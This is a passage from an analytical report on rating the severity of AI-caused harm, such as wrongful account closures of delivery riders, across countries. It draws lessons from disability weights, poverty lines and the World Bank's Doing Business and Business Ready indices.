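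All three riders' losses are negligible on this scale. B's rider, who earns about $2,200 a year, could lose four years' income and the loss would still be negligible. If a software fault closed many accounts at once, the total loss would reach "minor" after 10 riders in A, 27 in C and 69 in B. B would need even more riders at market exchange rates, because incomes in poor countries are lower at those rates than in international dollars. The privacy column avoids this bias by counting people, so a leak of 1,000 riders' locations gets the same rating in every country. A financial column could also count people, for example those who lost more than a month's income.

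Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this scale to survey 272 experts over three rounds. The experts gave "inequality and unemployment" a more than 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. On this scale, one person's lost livelihood is negligible but unemployment is among the gravest risks of AI, because the losses only register once they add up to billions. Saeri and colleagues concede that different types of harm at the same level may not be equally severe. For instance, an authoritarian government that nobody can remove might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million deaths at the same level.

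Small harms to many people are hard to rate on other scales as well. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) rated ten AI incidents against a set of criteria for deciding which ones need an international response. Two incidents, a wave of sexual deepfakes and psychological harm from chatbots, had prompted serious action by regulators but were not rated above level 3 in any category. Distress and loss of dignity did not fit the descriptions of the levels, and the criteria had no way to add up several 3s. The criteria flagged both incidents only because one step grouped cases with a common cause and rated them together. Thousands of wrongful closures by one fraud filter would also need to be grouped and rated together.

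Gomez and colleagues point to the EU's rules for disruptions at financial firms as a better model. One threshold in those rules is more than 10 per cent of users or 100,000 clients, which combines a relative limit with an absolute one. On a platform with 5,000 riders, 600 closures would meet that threshold, but they would not on a platform with a million.

A different definition can move one case by several levels. In an older classification from the AI Incident Database, negligible harm is minor inconvenience or expense that is "easily remedied", and moderate harm includes financial interests that were "materially affected". A closed account could be negligible in A, where a tribunal can reopen it, and moderate in B. These definitions take the person's circumstances into account, but the rater must decide what "easily" and "materially" mean in each country. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment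 for AI* (2025) includes job displacement in its scale, alongside deaths and damage in dollars, but its lowest level starts at $10 million of damage, so the scale can't be used to rate harm to a single rider.

### Ranking severity without amounts

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) avoid dollar thresholds by using only the order of severity. Raters may agree that bodily injury is worse than financial loss without agreeing on how much worse, and an ordinal scale needs only the order. In their demonstration, however, they rank who is harmed rather than the type of harm. From least to most severe, their order is artists and content creators, subjects, businesses, investors, workers, users, vulnerable groups, government and the general public. They call this order illustrative and let users replace it.

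They then take 816 expert annotations of cases from AIAAIC and calculate, for each category of harm, how far the victims sit towards the top of that order. With nine groups, the score simplifies to

score = (average rank of the groups harmed − 0.5) / 9.

Political and economic harm scores highest, at 0.85, and financial and business harm lowest, at 0.51. Workers rank fifth, so under the formula a category of harm that fell only on workers would score (5 − 0.5) / 9 = 0.50, whether they lost an hour's pay or lost a hand. If the annotators labelled the same riders "vulnerable", the score would be 0.72. Annotators in B might well use that label more often than those in A, and B would then score higher for the same events.

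Vei and colleagues tested the order by randomly swapping neighbouring groups up to five times. The rankings of harm categories barely changed, with correlations of 0.97 or more, but this test covers only small disagreements. When they allowed any order, the score for physical harm ranged from 0.13 to 0.86. Two countries that disagree about whose suffering matters most could therefore get very different results from identical cases.

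### Who assigns the ratings

A language model rates severity in the MIT tracker. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the first version worked. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet summarised the reports of an incident and identified the harms. In a second request, it then rated each harm from that structured information alone, because commentary in the original reports had led to mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a human's. Mylius doesn't claim that a level means the same in different categories, so adding a 3 for privacy to a 3 for financial loss isn't justified.

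Human raters also disagree. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement was 0.31, conventionally considered only "fair", on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and close ratings get more credit than distant ones. Several of the eight language models tested matched the reviewers' agreed ratings better than the reviewers had matched each other, though 0.31 is not hard to beat.

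The reviewers had to rely on the reports alone. That rule makes ratings easier to check, but it discards the facts that separate A from B. If a news story about B's rider doesn't mention that the rider had no insurance, the rater can't take it into account. Only the inferred rating can reflect such facts. On Giudici and colleagues' index, financial harm leans further towards the upper levels in the inferred ratings (0.368) than in the direct ones (0.306), so the model often infers more financial harm than the reports state. An assessor would need to know whether those inferences rest on details in the reports or on the model's general associations with the country.

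### Do people in different countries agree?

Health researchers have asked this question about illness for decades. To add up the damage that diseases do, they use disability weights, which run from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Five years with a condition weighted 0.2 count as much as one year of life lost. Researchers apply the same weights to every country.

Salomon, Vos and colleagues (2012), in *Common values in assessing health outcomes from disease and injury*, tested whether people in different countries judge the severity of health conditions similarly. They surveyed 13,902 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and 16,328 more from 167 countries through a website. Each person read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier. The researchers estimated the severity of each condition from how often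 people judged it healthier than others. The results of each survey correlated with the pooled results at 0.9 or higher, except in Bangladesh, where the correlation was 0.75.

Replications elsewhere have found less agreement. Neethling, Jelsma and colleagues (2016), in *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting*, used almost the same method to interview 677 people in Lavender Hill, a poor suburb of Cape Town. The global weights explained only 44 per cent of the variation in the local ones. An untreated forearm fracture had a weight of 0.488 in Lavender Hill and 0.043 globally. Respondents cared more about mobility than about mental ability, which makes sense where most work is physical.

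But some of the gap is probably noise. People in Lavender Hill rated moderately impaired vision as worse than blindness, and the researchers had to fit the results to the global scale because answers to a second set of questions contradicted the first. However, 93 per cent of the respondents to Salomon and colleagues' web survey had higher education, so the global weights may overstate how much the world agrees. An earlier study in Zimbabwe, cited by Neethling and colleagues, found that local health professionals ranked conditions much as the international experts did (a correlation of 0.91), but their correlation with the Zimbabwean public was only 0.34. Education may therefore affect how people rank conditions more than nationality does.

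In *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?*, Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) surveyed 37,318 people in Japan. The Japanese weights correlated highly with the global ones, which shows only that the two sets put conditions in a similar order, and 55 of the 226 comparable weights differed by more than a factor of two. Kidney failure treated by dialysis had a weight of 0.278 in Japan and 0.571 globally, so for the same number of patients, the estimated harm would be about half as large using the Japanese weight.

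Agreement seems weaker when people judge how bad someone's conduct is. In a survey published in 2021 by Jialun Aaron Jiang and colleagues, 1,696 internet users in eight countries rated the severity of different kinds of harmful online content. People in every country rated some kinds far worse than others, but the kinds they rated worst varied significantly between countries. Opinions about software that monitors workers will probably also vary more between countries than opinions about broken arms do, because they depend on what people think an employer has a right to know.

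Salomon and colleagues deliberately asked people who was healthier rather than who was worse off. They expected more agreement about losses of health than about losses of welfare, since the same illness can reduce a person's welfare less in a country with health and disability insurance. The harm a rider suffers from a closed account is almost entirely a loss of welfare, so the high agreement about illness is weak evidence for a universal score here.

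Their method offers a way to account for insurance. It gives some injuries one weight with treatment and another without. Losing a leg, for example, has a weight of 0.021 if treated and 0.164 if not. The weights are the same in every country, but a country where fewer people get treatment has more measured harm. An assessor could likewise give separate weights to "lost an account for six weeks, insurance paid 60 per cent" and "lost an account for six weeks, no insurance or savings". B would score worse than A because more of its riders are in the second situation, and no one would have to decide that a given hardship is worse in B.

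### A poverty line for lost income

Poverty statistics combine absolute and relative standards in a single formula. An absolute line is the same in every country. The World Bank's international poverty line, based on the national poverty lines of low-income countries, has been $3.00 per person per day since June 2025, in international dollars at 2021 prices. A relative line rises with a country's living standards, because people in richer countries need more to take part in ordinary life. A delivery rider needs a smartphone in any country, but someone in a rich country may also need one to book a doctor or pay a bill.

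A purely relative line, such as half the median income, fails in very poor countries. If the median is $3 a day, half of it is $1.50, and someone on $2 would not count as poor. The World Bank's societal poverty line prevents this by adding a floor:

societal line = the larger of $3.00 and ($1.30 + half the country's median daily consumption or income per person).

With a median of $3, the second amount is $2.80, so the line stays at $3.00. With a median of $60, the line is $31.30. The line starts to rise once the median passes $3.40.

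Suppose that the median is $50 a day in A, $5 in B and $12 in C. The three riders then compare as follows.

| | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily income after the closure | $36 | $2.50 | $6 |
| Societal line | $26.30 | $3.80 | $7.30 |
| Below the international line ($3.00)? | No | Yes | No |
| Below the societal line? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shortfall from the societal line | – | $1.30 (34% of the line) | $1.30 (18% of the line) |

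Under the absolute line, only the closure in B pushes the rider into poverty. Under the societal line, the closure in C does too, though the rider there can still afford food but perhaps not the rent or the phone contract. The riders in B and C fall short by the same amount, but that amount is a much larger share of what B's rider needs.

Counting the people whom a closure pushes below a line would miss those already below it. If another rider in B lived on $2.80 a day and fell to $1.40, that rider would cross neither line despite losing half of a very small income. An assessor should therefore measure how much the closure adds to the shortfall, which is $1.40 a day for this rider. A's rider scores zero on that measure, but most people would still call losing 40 per cent of one's income a harm, so a rubric also needs to include the share of income lost.

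Real riders rarely live alone, and the World Bank's poverty lines apply to each member of a household. If B's rider supports three other people on that $6 a day, each of the four lives on $1.50 a day, and the family was poor before the software had any effect.

### Whose judgement should set the weights?

Supporters of universal weights worry most that people adjust to bad conditions and stop describing them as bad. Salomon and colleagues mention this as a reason not to rely on patients alone, since people with a chronic condition may come to underrate it, and Amartya Sen's comparison of Kerala and Bihar shows the same effect in reported illness. If riders in B set the weights for B, closures there could look mild because platforms had always closed accounts without warning. A company could then test its harshest software where workers expected least and point to the low severity scores.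 Universal weights give a month without income the same severity whoever suffers it.

There is also a practical argument for using the same weights everywhere. If each country uses its own, a gap between two countries' scores may come from the harms or from the weights, which defeats the purpose of comparing them.

Opponents of universal weights object first to who chose them. According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, ten health experts set the first global disability weights, for 483 conditions. *Escaping the metric-driven governance trap in global health* argues that such experts came mostly from rich countries and set weights for illnesses they had never lived with. Later revisions drew on more than 60,000 members of the public. The usual reason for asking the public is that its views should guide policy in a democracy, but by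 that logic South Africans should set the weights for South African policy. AI severity scales are open to the same complaint at an earlier stage, when someone chooses which types of harm to include. One tracker covers ten types, and labour is not among them.

Critics of universal weights don't necessarily want lower scores for poor countries. *Economic evaluations of onchocerciasis interventions*, on a parasitic disease that can cause blindness, points out that universal weights ignore how much worse an illness may be for people in poverty. *The impact of social and psychological consequences of disease* adds that a symptom that hardly matters in one society may carry severe stigma in another. The surveys partly support these objections. Respondents in Lavender Hill gave untreated injuries far higher weights than the global study did, and of the Japanese weights that differed from the global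 ones by more than a factor of two, three-quarters were higher. Local weights therefore don't always excuse bad conditions, but these respondents were judging imaginary patients, and people may judge less clearly the treatment they have come to expect from their own employer.

The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Lowered expectations mostly distort judgements of how wrong something is and how much it bothers people. They have much less effect on facts such as how many weeks a rider went without pay, so an assessor can record these the same way everywhere. Foreign priorities mostly affect which harms are listed and how they are weighted. Reasonable people can disagree about these choices, which can decide a ranking.

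Suppose software harms riders in two ways, through intrusive monitoring and through lost income. Per 100,000 riders, country A has 10 cases of monitoring and 2 of lost income, and country B has 3 and 5. If both harms have a weight of 0.2, A scores 2.4 and B scores 1.6, so A looks worse. If riders in B set the weights, they might choose 0.05 for monitoring and 0.4 for lost income. A would then score 1.3 and B 2.15, so B would look worse.

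An assessor who publishes only one pair of scores makes a political choice without disclosing it. It would be more honest to publish the harms separately and to show the ranking under weights from surveys in each of the countries compared, including informal workers and people with little schooling. If B looks worse under every set of weights, the choice of weights doesn't affect the ranking. If the order changes, as it does here, the assessor should say that the ranking depends on values. A few protections, such as freedom from forced labour, should not depend on anyone's weights. Labour law sets minimum standards for these that apply whatever the local norm, and a local survey should never lower the score of a harm that breaches one.

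## What went wrong when the World Bank ranked countries' business and labour rules?

For nearly two decades, the World Bank scored countries' rules for firms and workers against a single set of criteria. Its *Doing Business* report covered 133 economies in its first edition, in 2003, and 190 in its last, in 2019. Newspapers put the ranking on their front pages, politicians campaigned on it, and the Bank used the data to justify, plan or monitor 681 projects worth $15.5 billion. The Bank closed *Doing Business* in September 2021, after staff said they had altered data under pressure. Even with unaltered data, the ranking would have left out informal work, scored laws that nobody enforced, and moved countries up or down when nothing in them had changed. An index of AI harm could make the same mistakes.

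### One imaginary firm in every country

The Bank's staff invented a firm, described it in a questionnaire, and asked lawyers, accountants and officials in each country what the rules would require of it. *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), a review of the project for the Bank by a panel of outside economists, describes the labour version, "Employing Workers". The firm was a supermarket or grocery store with 60 employees in the country's largest business city, and the worker was a 19-year-old full-time cashier with a year's experience. The store obeyed every rule and gave its staff only what the law or a collective agreement required. The experts reported, for example, whether the store could hire people on fixed-term contracts for permanent tasks, what premium it owed for night work, and how many weeks' pay it owed a worker it made redundant.

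The imaginary store works much like an anchoring vignette. Because the store is the same in every country, differences in the answers should come from the rules and not from the firm's size or industry. The method is also cheap because it needs a few experts per country instead of a survey of thousands of people. An assessor of AI harm could copy it by asking lawyers what a platform must do before it closes the account of a rider who has worked in the country's largest city for a year.

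Basing the comparison on a standard imaginary firm made it less realistic. Alfaro and colleagues used the Bank's Enterprise Surveys, in which managers of real firms describe their own experience, to compare the age, ownership and legal form of firms across countries. The differences were so large that a kind of firm common in one country can be rare or unknown in another. The Bank's imaginary firm also varied by topic. It made ceramic flowerpots in the tax questions and ran a hotel with 201 employees in the insolvency questions.

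For labour rules, the biggest omission is the informal economy. Suppose that the law in country A gives a dismissed worker 6 weeks' pay and covers 90 per cent of workers, while the law in country B gives 12 weeks' pay and covers 20 per cent. Judged by the cashier's case, B is twice as strict as A. B would therefore score lower than A on a rubric that favours employers and higher on one that favours workers. Both scores would be wrong about the country as a whole, because even if every employer obeys the law, the entitlement averages 5.4 weeks per worker in A and 2.4 in B.

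Alfaro and colleagues suggest using two or three typical firms and weighting each by how common it is in the country. For delivery work, the cases might be an employed rider, a contractor, and someone who rents another rider's account. The third case is hard to score because a lawyer may only be able to say that the arrangement breaks the platform's terms.

### From answers to a rank

The Bank converted each answer, *y*, into a score from 0 to 100:

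score = 100 × (worst − *y*) / (worst − best)

"Best" and "worst" were usually the most extreme values the Bank had recorded for any country. The 2020 edition had 41 such scores. The Bank averaged them into ten topic scores, averaged those into one number, and ranked countries by it.

Scores were bunched in the middle, so a small change could move a country many places in the ranking. Suppose 30 countries have overall scores spread evenly between 68 and 72. One extra point moves a country past seven or eight others. Its government can gain that point by raising its score on just one of the ten topics by ten points, perhaps by putting a single form online. Near the top or bottom, where scores are further apart, the same reform might not change the country's rank.

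To use the formula, someone also has to decide which end of each scale is best. Taking fewer days to register a company is plainly better, but employers and workers would disagree about severance pay. The Bank took the employers' view and scored lower severance pay as better.

### The dispute over "Employing Workers"

The scoring grew out of academic research. In *The Regulation of Labor* (2004), Botero, Djankov and colleagues compared labour laws in 85 countries and found that heavier regulation was associated with lower labour force participation and higher unemployment. Simeon Djankov, a founder of Doing Business, later explained that the team had been thinking of the Soviet bloc's centrally planned economies, where overregulation had wasted talent and resources.

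A country got the best labour rating for having the fewest rules. The International Trade Union Confederation's *World Bank 'Doing Business'* (2011) lists Belarus, Afghanistan, Saudi Arabia and Haiti among the countries with excellent ratings. France, Germany, the Netherlands and three Nordic countries were in the worst group of rich countries. In April 2007 the Bank named Georgia its top business reformer of the year, partly because of its labour reforms. The ILO's committee of experts found that those reforms and Georgia's labour practices did not conform to four of the eight conventions on core labour standards.

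Researchers, several of them at the ILO, objected early, including Janine Berg and Sandrine Cazes in *Policymaking Gone Awry* (2008). Lee, McCann and Torm (2008), in *The World Bank's "Employing Workers" index*, reviewed the studies behind the index and found conceptual and empirical problems. The index measured the difficulty of hiring, the rigidity of working hours and the difficulty of firing, all burdens on employers. It did not count what workers gained from the same rules. Lee and McCann (2025), in *The World Bank's Business Ready Project*, add that the Bank assumed every country fully applied its laws, and also assumed what effects those laws had.

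Djankov and Rita Ramalho, who defended the index, accepted in 2009 that laws against exploitation and unfair dismissal are vital to workers' well-being, but argued that rigid rules discourage formal hiring and push people into informal work. A strict law could then help a cashier but hurt a street vendor who would have liked a cashier's job. Some evidence supports them. James Heckman and Carmen Pagés estimated that reducing job protection in the average Latin American country to the American level would raise total employment by almost 6 per cent. Gordon Betcherman's 2012 review found that most studies of developing countries reported negative effects on employment, though sometimes small ones.

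This evidence justifies concern about excessive rules, but not a scoring system that treats fewer rules as better at every level. In one study that Alfaro and colleagues cite, minimum wages reduced formal manufacturing employment in Colombia but had no effect in Mexico. Colombia's minimum was close to the average wage, whereas Mexico's was so low that it hardly affected anyone's pay. The Bank's Independent Evaluation Group (IEG), which reviews the Bank's work, found no significant association between the labour indicator and employment, according to the ITUC's *From Doing Business to B-Ready* (2025).

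The causal claim in the original research was also weaker than it looked. To rule out the possibility that unemployment leads to strict labour laws rather than the reverse, Botero and colleagues used each country's legal tradition, such as English common law or French civil law, as a source of differences in labour law that unemployment could not have caused. This works only if legal tradition affects jobs through labour law alone. But Alfaro and colleagues point out that Djankov and other researchers had used the same traditions to explain why court procedures are more formal in some countries than in others, and slow, formal courts might reduce employment too.

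An assessor of AI harm would face a similar argument. If country A's law makes a platform pay someone to check every account closure, the platform may sign up fewer riders, and a count of wrongful closures would miss the people it turned away. The sensible response is to count those people too, since the argument gives no reason to treat the lack of such a check as a benefit to workers.

The Bank kept adjusting the indicator in response to its critics. Alfaro and colleagues give the history edition by edition. Each edition was dated the year after it came out.

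| Edition | Change to the labour indicator |
|---|---|
| 2004 | First version, called "Hiring and Firing Workers" |
| 2005 | Adds the cost of dismissing a worker, in weeks of wages |
| 2008 | Treats up to 8 weeks' pay on dismissal as no cost |
| 2010 | Cuts the imaginary firm from 201 employees to 60, and stops rewarding minimum wages for being below $1.25 a day |
| 2011 | Leaves labour out of the overall ranking |
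| 2016 | Adds questions on job quality, outside the ranking |
| 2021 (never published) | Drops labour from the report entirely |

Under the thresholds introduced in 2008 and 2010, a country gained nothing by cutting protection below a set level. The ITUC complained that some of the later thresholds, on working hours and annual leave, contradicted ILO conventions, and that the Bank still rewarded lower protection above the thresholds.

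In October 2009 the Bank told its staff to stop using the labour indicator in policy advice. It said it removed labour from the ranking because the indicator did not account for the benefits of job protection and matched the letter but not the spirit of ILO conventions. The ILO, unions and several governments had complained, and the US Congress had applied pressure. The Bank's president, Robert Zoellick, planned to bring the indicator back once it covered worker protection as well as costs to firms, but senior managers never supported the worker protection measure.

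### What the law requires and what firms experience

Doing Business assumed that the cashier's employer obeyed every rule, but real firms often don't. In 2015, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett tested how much this mattered by comparing Doing Business with the Enterprise Surveys. Both sources estimate roughly how long it takes to start a business. Across countries, the correlation between the two estimates was nearly zero, so a country's speed in Doing Business gave almost no indication of whether its firms reported short waits.

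Part of the gap comes from the questions. Doing Business asked experts for the median time to complete every required step, with a minimum of one day per step unless the step was online. The Enterprise Surveys asked managers whether they had applied for an operating licence in the past two years and, if so, how long it took. A licence is only one part of starting a business. The firms and their behaviour also differed. The Enterprise Surveys covered real firms, while Doing Business assumed an imaginary one that never skipped a step, paid a bribe or used personal connections at the ministry. The two sets of figures would therefore measure different things even if both were accurate.

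The Doing Business team described some of its expert estimates as de facto measures. Alfaro and colleagues disagreed, arguing that a lawyer's estimate of how long a procedure would take a law-abiding firm describes regulatory practice at best, and that only the experience of actual firms is de facto. An assessor of AI harm should be equally strict. For example, a lawyer in country C might say that the law requires a platform to answer a rider's appeal within ten days, while a rider who appealed in March has heard nothing. Only the rider's account is evidence of what happens in practice.

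A study of public procurement by Erica Bosio and colleagues suggests that the link between rules and results can even reverse from one country to another. They asked experts in many countries about procurement laws, how officials applied them, and results such as delays, overspending and poor quality. Countries with better practice had better results, but the laws did not correlate with results overall. Heavier regulation was associated with better results where the public sector was weak and worse results where it was strong. The researchers explained this with a model in which strict rules restrain bad officials but also stop good ones from using their judgement. The experts' opinions about practice may have influenced their opinions about results, although the results also correlated with outside measures of road quality.

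If labour rules behave in the same way, a rubric that adds points for each extra rule will be wrong for some countries, and so will one that deducts points. For example, a requirement to log every automated decision might protect riders in country B, where nobody would otherwise keep a record, but only add paperwork in country A, where a tribunal already requires one.

The labour data also came from few experts. Doing Business 2020 had 1,199 respondents on labour worldwide, the fewest of any topic, compared with 2,463 on starting a business.

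| | One or two respondents | Three to five | More than five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a business | 9% of economies | 19% | 72% |
| Employing workers | 19% | 36% | 45% |
| All topics | 14% | 31% | 56% |

In nearly a fifth of economies, then, one lawyer's misreading could change the country's labour data. Many respondents worked for law firms, whose clients tend to be more like the supermarket than a market stall. Alfaro and colleagues found no list from which the Bank drew its experts and called the selection haphazard. Some experts had also let the Bank publish their names, and Bank staff told the panel they believed officials in several countries had instructed experts how to answer.

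### Rankings that moved without a reform

The Bank often revised its methods. It made nine changes to the tax topic over six occasions. Each change could alter a country's rank even if the country had done nothing. Suppose a country scores 80 on each of three components of a topic, and the Bank adds a fourth on which the country scores 20. The topic score falls from 80 to 65, and the overall score falls by 1.5 points. In the middle of the ranking in the earlier example, where scores are close together, the country would drop about eleven places.

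In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the World Bank's chief economist, said publicly that changes to the formulas had produced misleading movements in the rankings. His complaint centred on Chile, whose rank had fallen under the socialist president Michelle Bachelet and risen under the conservative Sebastián Piñera, so the Bank's figures seemed to favour one side of Chilean politics. Romer apologised to Chile, but later said he had seen no sign that anyone had manipulated the numbers. Even without manipulation, a voter who read that Chile had dropped would reasonably have blamed the government, when much of the drop came from the new formulas.

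Recalculating earlier years with the new method would make them comparable with later ones, but Alfaro and colleagues warn that this is sometimes impossible because nobody collected the necessary data at the time. Trackers of AI harm already have this problem. The MIT tracker, for instance, has gone from ten types of harm to thirteen, so an assessor can compare totals over time only after somebody has rated the older incidents for the new types. If the older incidents can't be rated, the assessor should publish the old and new series side by side for at least one year.

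### Altered data

The other failure was deliberate manipulation of data. In June 2020, members of the Doing Business team told their managers about irregularities in the 2018 and 2020 editions. The Bank announced the irregularities in August and suspended the report. The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), found that nine of the 15 team members interviewed said Bank managers had pressured them, directly or indirectly, to manipulate data. Eight of those nine said they had done so. They had not reported it earlier because they feared retaliation.

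Staff changed the positions of four countries. They raised China in the 2018 edition, and in the 2020 edition they raised Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates and lowered Azerbaijan. As a result, the 2020 edition ranked Saudi Arabia as the world's top reformer and left Azerbaijan out of the top ten.

The Bank required three people to approve each country's data on each topic, but the software did not enforce this. Reviewers had not fully documented their approval in 37 per cent of cases for the 2018 edition, though that figure fell to almost zero by 2020. Better compliance would not have been enough, because five of the nine irregularities that staff reported had passed all three levels of review, and reviewers cannot stop a false figure that their own manager has asked for.

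The Bank also had reason to please the countries it scored. It sold advice to governments, including those of China and Saudi Arabia, on how to improve their Doing Business scores. Alfaro and colleagues called this an apparent conflict of interest. A body that rated countries on AI harm would be in the same position if it sold them advice on AI regulation or depended on technology companies for money or data.

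The Bank also hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. According to Lee and McCann's summary, the lawyers found that procedures were deficient, the team's culture was toxic, and the advisory business put the data at risk. They also reported that staff had raised China's ranking from 85th to 78th after pressure from senior staff in the office of the Bank's president and from Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said that she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role. In October 2021 the IMF's executive board concluded that its own review had not conclusively shown that she played an improper role, and expressed full confidence in her.

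Some cases fall between honest revision and manipulation. Late in producing the 2020 edition, a senior director changed the scoring of the topic on protecting minority investors, which altered the overall ranking. The managers who later reviewed the change called it technically sound and consistent across countries, but accepted that it had come too late and without enough consultation. Someone who has seen the results can choose a reasonable formula because of whom it benefits. Assessors of AI harm can prevent this by fixing and publishing the scoring rules before they see the year's data.

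### What the reviewers recommended

Reviewers had criticised the overall ranking twice before the scandal. In 2008 the IEG found the ranking useful but pointed out that it relied on few respondents, assumed that less regulation was better, and jumped after small changes. In 2013 an independent panel recommended dropping it. The Bank's managers refused because the ranking attracted interest and helped them start more detailed conversations with governments. They also argued that somebody else would produce a ranking from the scores anyway.

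Alfaro and colleagues repeated the recommendation in 2021. They accepted that other groups might make their own rankings, but thought it a good thing that the Bank and its clients would probably take those less seriously. They also recommended that the Bank should:

- survey representative samples of real firms about their experience, and keep lawyers for questions about the law itself
- publish each topic's data, together with every expert's anonymous answers and the code that combines them
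- use many more experts, chosen at random from a pool of qualified people
- stop selling advice on scores
- restore the labour data, without ranking countries on them.

The last point was a change from the 2013 panel, which had wanted the labour indicator permanently removed. Alfaro and colleagues thought that researchers needed the data because the effects of labour rules remained unsettled, and that most of the harm came from the ranking. The history partly supports them. After the Bank took labour out of the ranking in 2010, it kept publishing the data for nearly a decade, and governments could no longer climb the ranking by cutting severance pay. But the ITUC argues that the pressure to deregulate continued. It says that Indonesia's Omnibus Law of 2020, which weakened labour protections, was partly an attempt to improve the country's place in Doing Business. Labour no longer counted towards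 the ranking, so the law's labour provisions could not have raised Indonesia's place directly. The ranking may have encouraged deregulation in general, or the government may have used it to justify changes it already wanted.

The panel's report is dated 1 September 2021. The Bank closed Doing Business on 16 September and released the report four days later. The Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* also concluded from the episode that the Bank should generally avoid using such global indicators as explicit targets in its projects. A government whose loan depends on a score has a strong reason to change the score in the easiest way available.

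### Business Ready

The Bank launched a successor, Business Ready, in October 2024. The first edition covered 50 economies and the second 101. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) used answers from about 5,000 local experts and 58,000 firms, and the Bank promised a full edition with 164 economies by the end of 2026. In October 2026 the Bank reported that its firm surveys had covered 164 economies in a single cycle.

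The new rubric scores ten topics, including labour, on three pillars each. For labour, the World Bank's *General Methodology* describes the pillars as the quality of the rules, public services such as unemployment insurance and labour inspectorates, and how the rules and services work in practice. Experts supply the data for the first two pillars, and firms supply most of the data for the third. The topic score is the average of the three pillar scores.

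The Bank followed the 2021 panel's advice in part.

| Recommendation in 2021 | Business Ready |
|---|---|
| Ask real firms about their experience | Yes, but only registered firms |
| Use many more experts, chosen at random | Usually three to five per questionnaire, chosen by Bank staff |
| Publish the underlying data | Yes, with tools for reproducing the results |
| Drop the overall score and ranking | No overall score, but countries grouped into fifths by topic and by pillar |
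| Restore labour data without ranking countries | Restored, but scored and grouped like other topics |

According to the World Bank's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the new index uses at least three experts in most economies, so it no longer relies on a single lawyer. But Doing Business averaged more than seven respondents per topic and economy, so the typical pool has become smaller. The World Bank also dropped the overall ranking, but people still make their own. Lee and McCann cite a Georgian broadcaster that announced in October 2024 that Georgia ranked third in the new index.

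### How Business Ready scores labour

For each indicator, the Bank can award points for flexibility to firms, for benefits to society, or both. One group of labour indicators, "Workers' Conditions", covers whether the law protects basic rights and requires things like a minimum wage, notice and severance pay. Another, "Employment Restrictions and Costs", measures how little the law demands of employers, and carries 13 points for flexibility and only 2 for social benefits. Lee and McCann examined this second group and compared it with the laws of other countries.

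| Subject | What earns points | What countries do |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term contracts | No restrictions | 89% regulate them |
| Night work | No compulsory extra pay | About 66% require some compensation, and 44% extra pay |
| Working hours | No restrictions on overtime up to 56 hours a week | Most limit normal hours to 48 or fewer |
| Severance pay | Low amounts | 74% require redundancy pay |
| Individual dismissal | No approval from a third party | 90% do not require approval |

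Lee and McCann conclude that a country can get top marks for laws that permit very poor jobs. Their comparison is strongest on fixed-term contracts. It is weaker on dismissal, where the Bank agrees with the great majority of countries, and on night work, where more than half of countries require no extra pay. The comparison on hours is inexact, because a 48-hour limit on normal hours may still allow overtime. But regular 56-hour weeks are dangerous to health, and the rubric counts it as a strength when a country can permit them.

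The two groups of indicators can also conflict. A country gets points for requiring severance pay and more points for keeping it low, so it scores highest if its law requires very little. Nearly every legal system protects basic rights on paper and gets the same marks for them, so most of the variation between countries' scores comes from costs to employers.

Lee and McCann and the ITUC both criticise the Bank's evidence, and their criticism holds however strict one thinks labour law should be. The Bank checks workers' rights mainly by asking lawyers about the law, but checks firms' burdens by asking firms. It does not ask workers whether they can join a union or whether they received the severance pay they were owed. In this invented example, countries A and C have matching laws, so both score 80 on the first pillar. A has better public services and scores 80 on the second pillar to C's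 50. The third pillar includes the time and cost of dismissing a worker. Employers in A give notice and pay severance, while many in C do neither because no inspector will come, so dismissals in C look quick and cheap.

| | Country A | Country C |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 80 | 80 |
| Public services | 80 | 50 |
| Efficiency in practice | 50 | 80 |
| Labour score | 70 | 70 |

Countries A and C tie because C loses points on one pillar for failing to enforce its laws and gains them back on another. Adding de facto data made the index worse at telling A from C, since the data came from only one side of the employment relationship. A measure of AI harm that relied on platforms to report how smoothly their account closures went would have the same flaw.

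The ITUC also objects that the Bank deducts points when the law makes employers contribute directly to unemployment, health or pension schemes. Country A's unemployment insurance could therefore lower its score if employers help to fund it. The Bank prefers governments to pay for these schemes from general taxation, but many poor countries can't raise enough tax to do so. The ITUC wants the Bank to drop the labour topic and leave labour policy to negotiations between governments, employers and unions.

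The Bank replies that the topic covers all five of the ILO's fundamental principles and rights at work, draws on more than twenty other conventions, and splits points evenly between workers' conditions and restrictions on employers. It gives no social points for limits on firing because these may help people who already have formal jobs while harming the unemployed and informal workers. Djankov and Ramalho make the same argument, which is a fair reason for leaving such rules unscored. But the Bank still scores them as costs to firms, so a country loses points for a rule whose overall effect the Bank considers ambiguous.

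The Bank also states that Business Ready does not measure informality or collect data from informal firms. It has added questions about platform work to the labour questionnaire, but the standard case is a permanent employee over 25 in a formal job with a private firm, which still excludes delivery riders in most countries.

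## How do rule-of-law indices compare countries, and how well?

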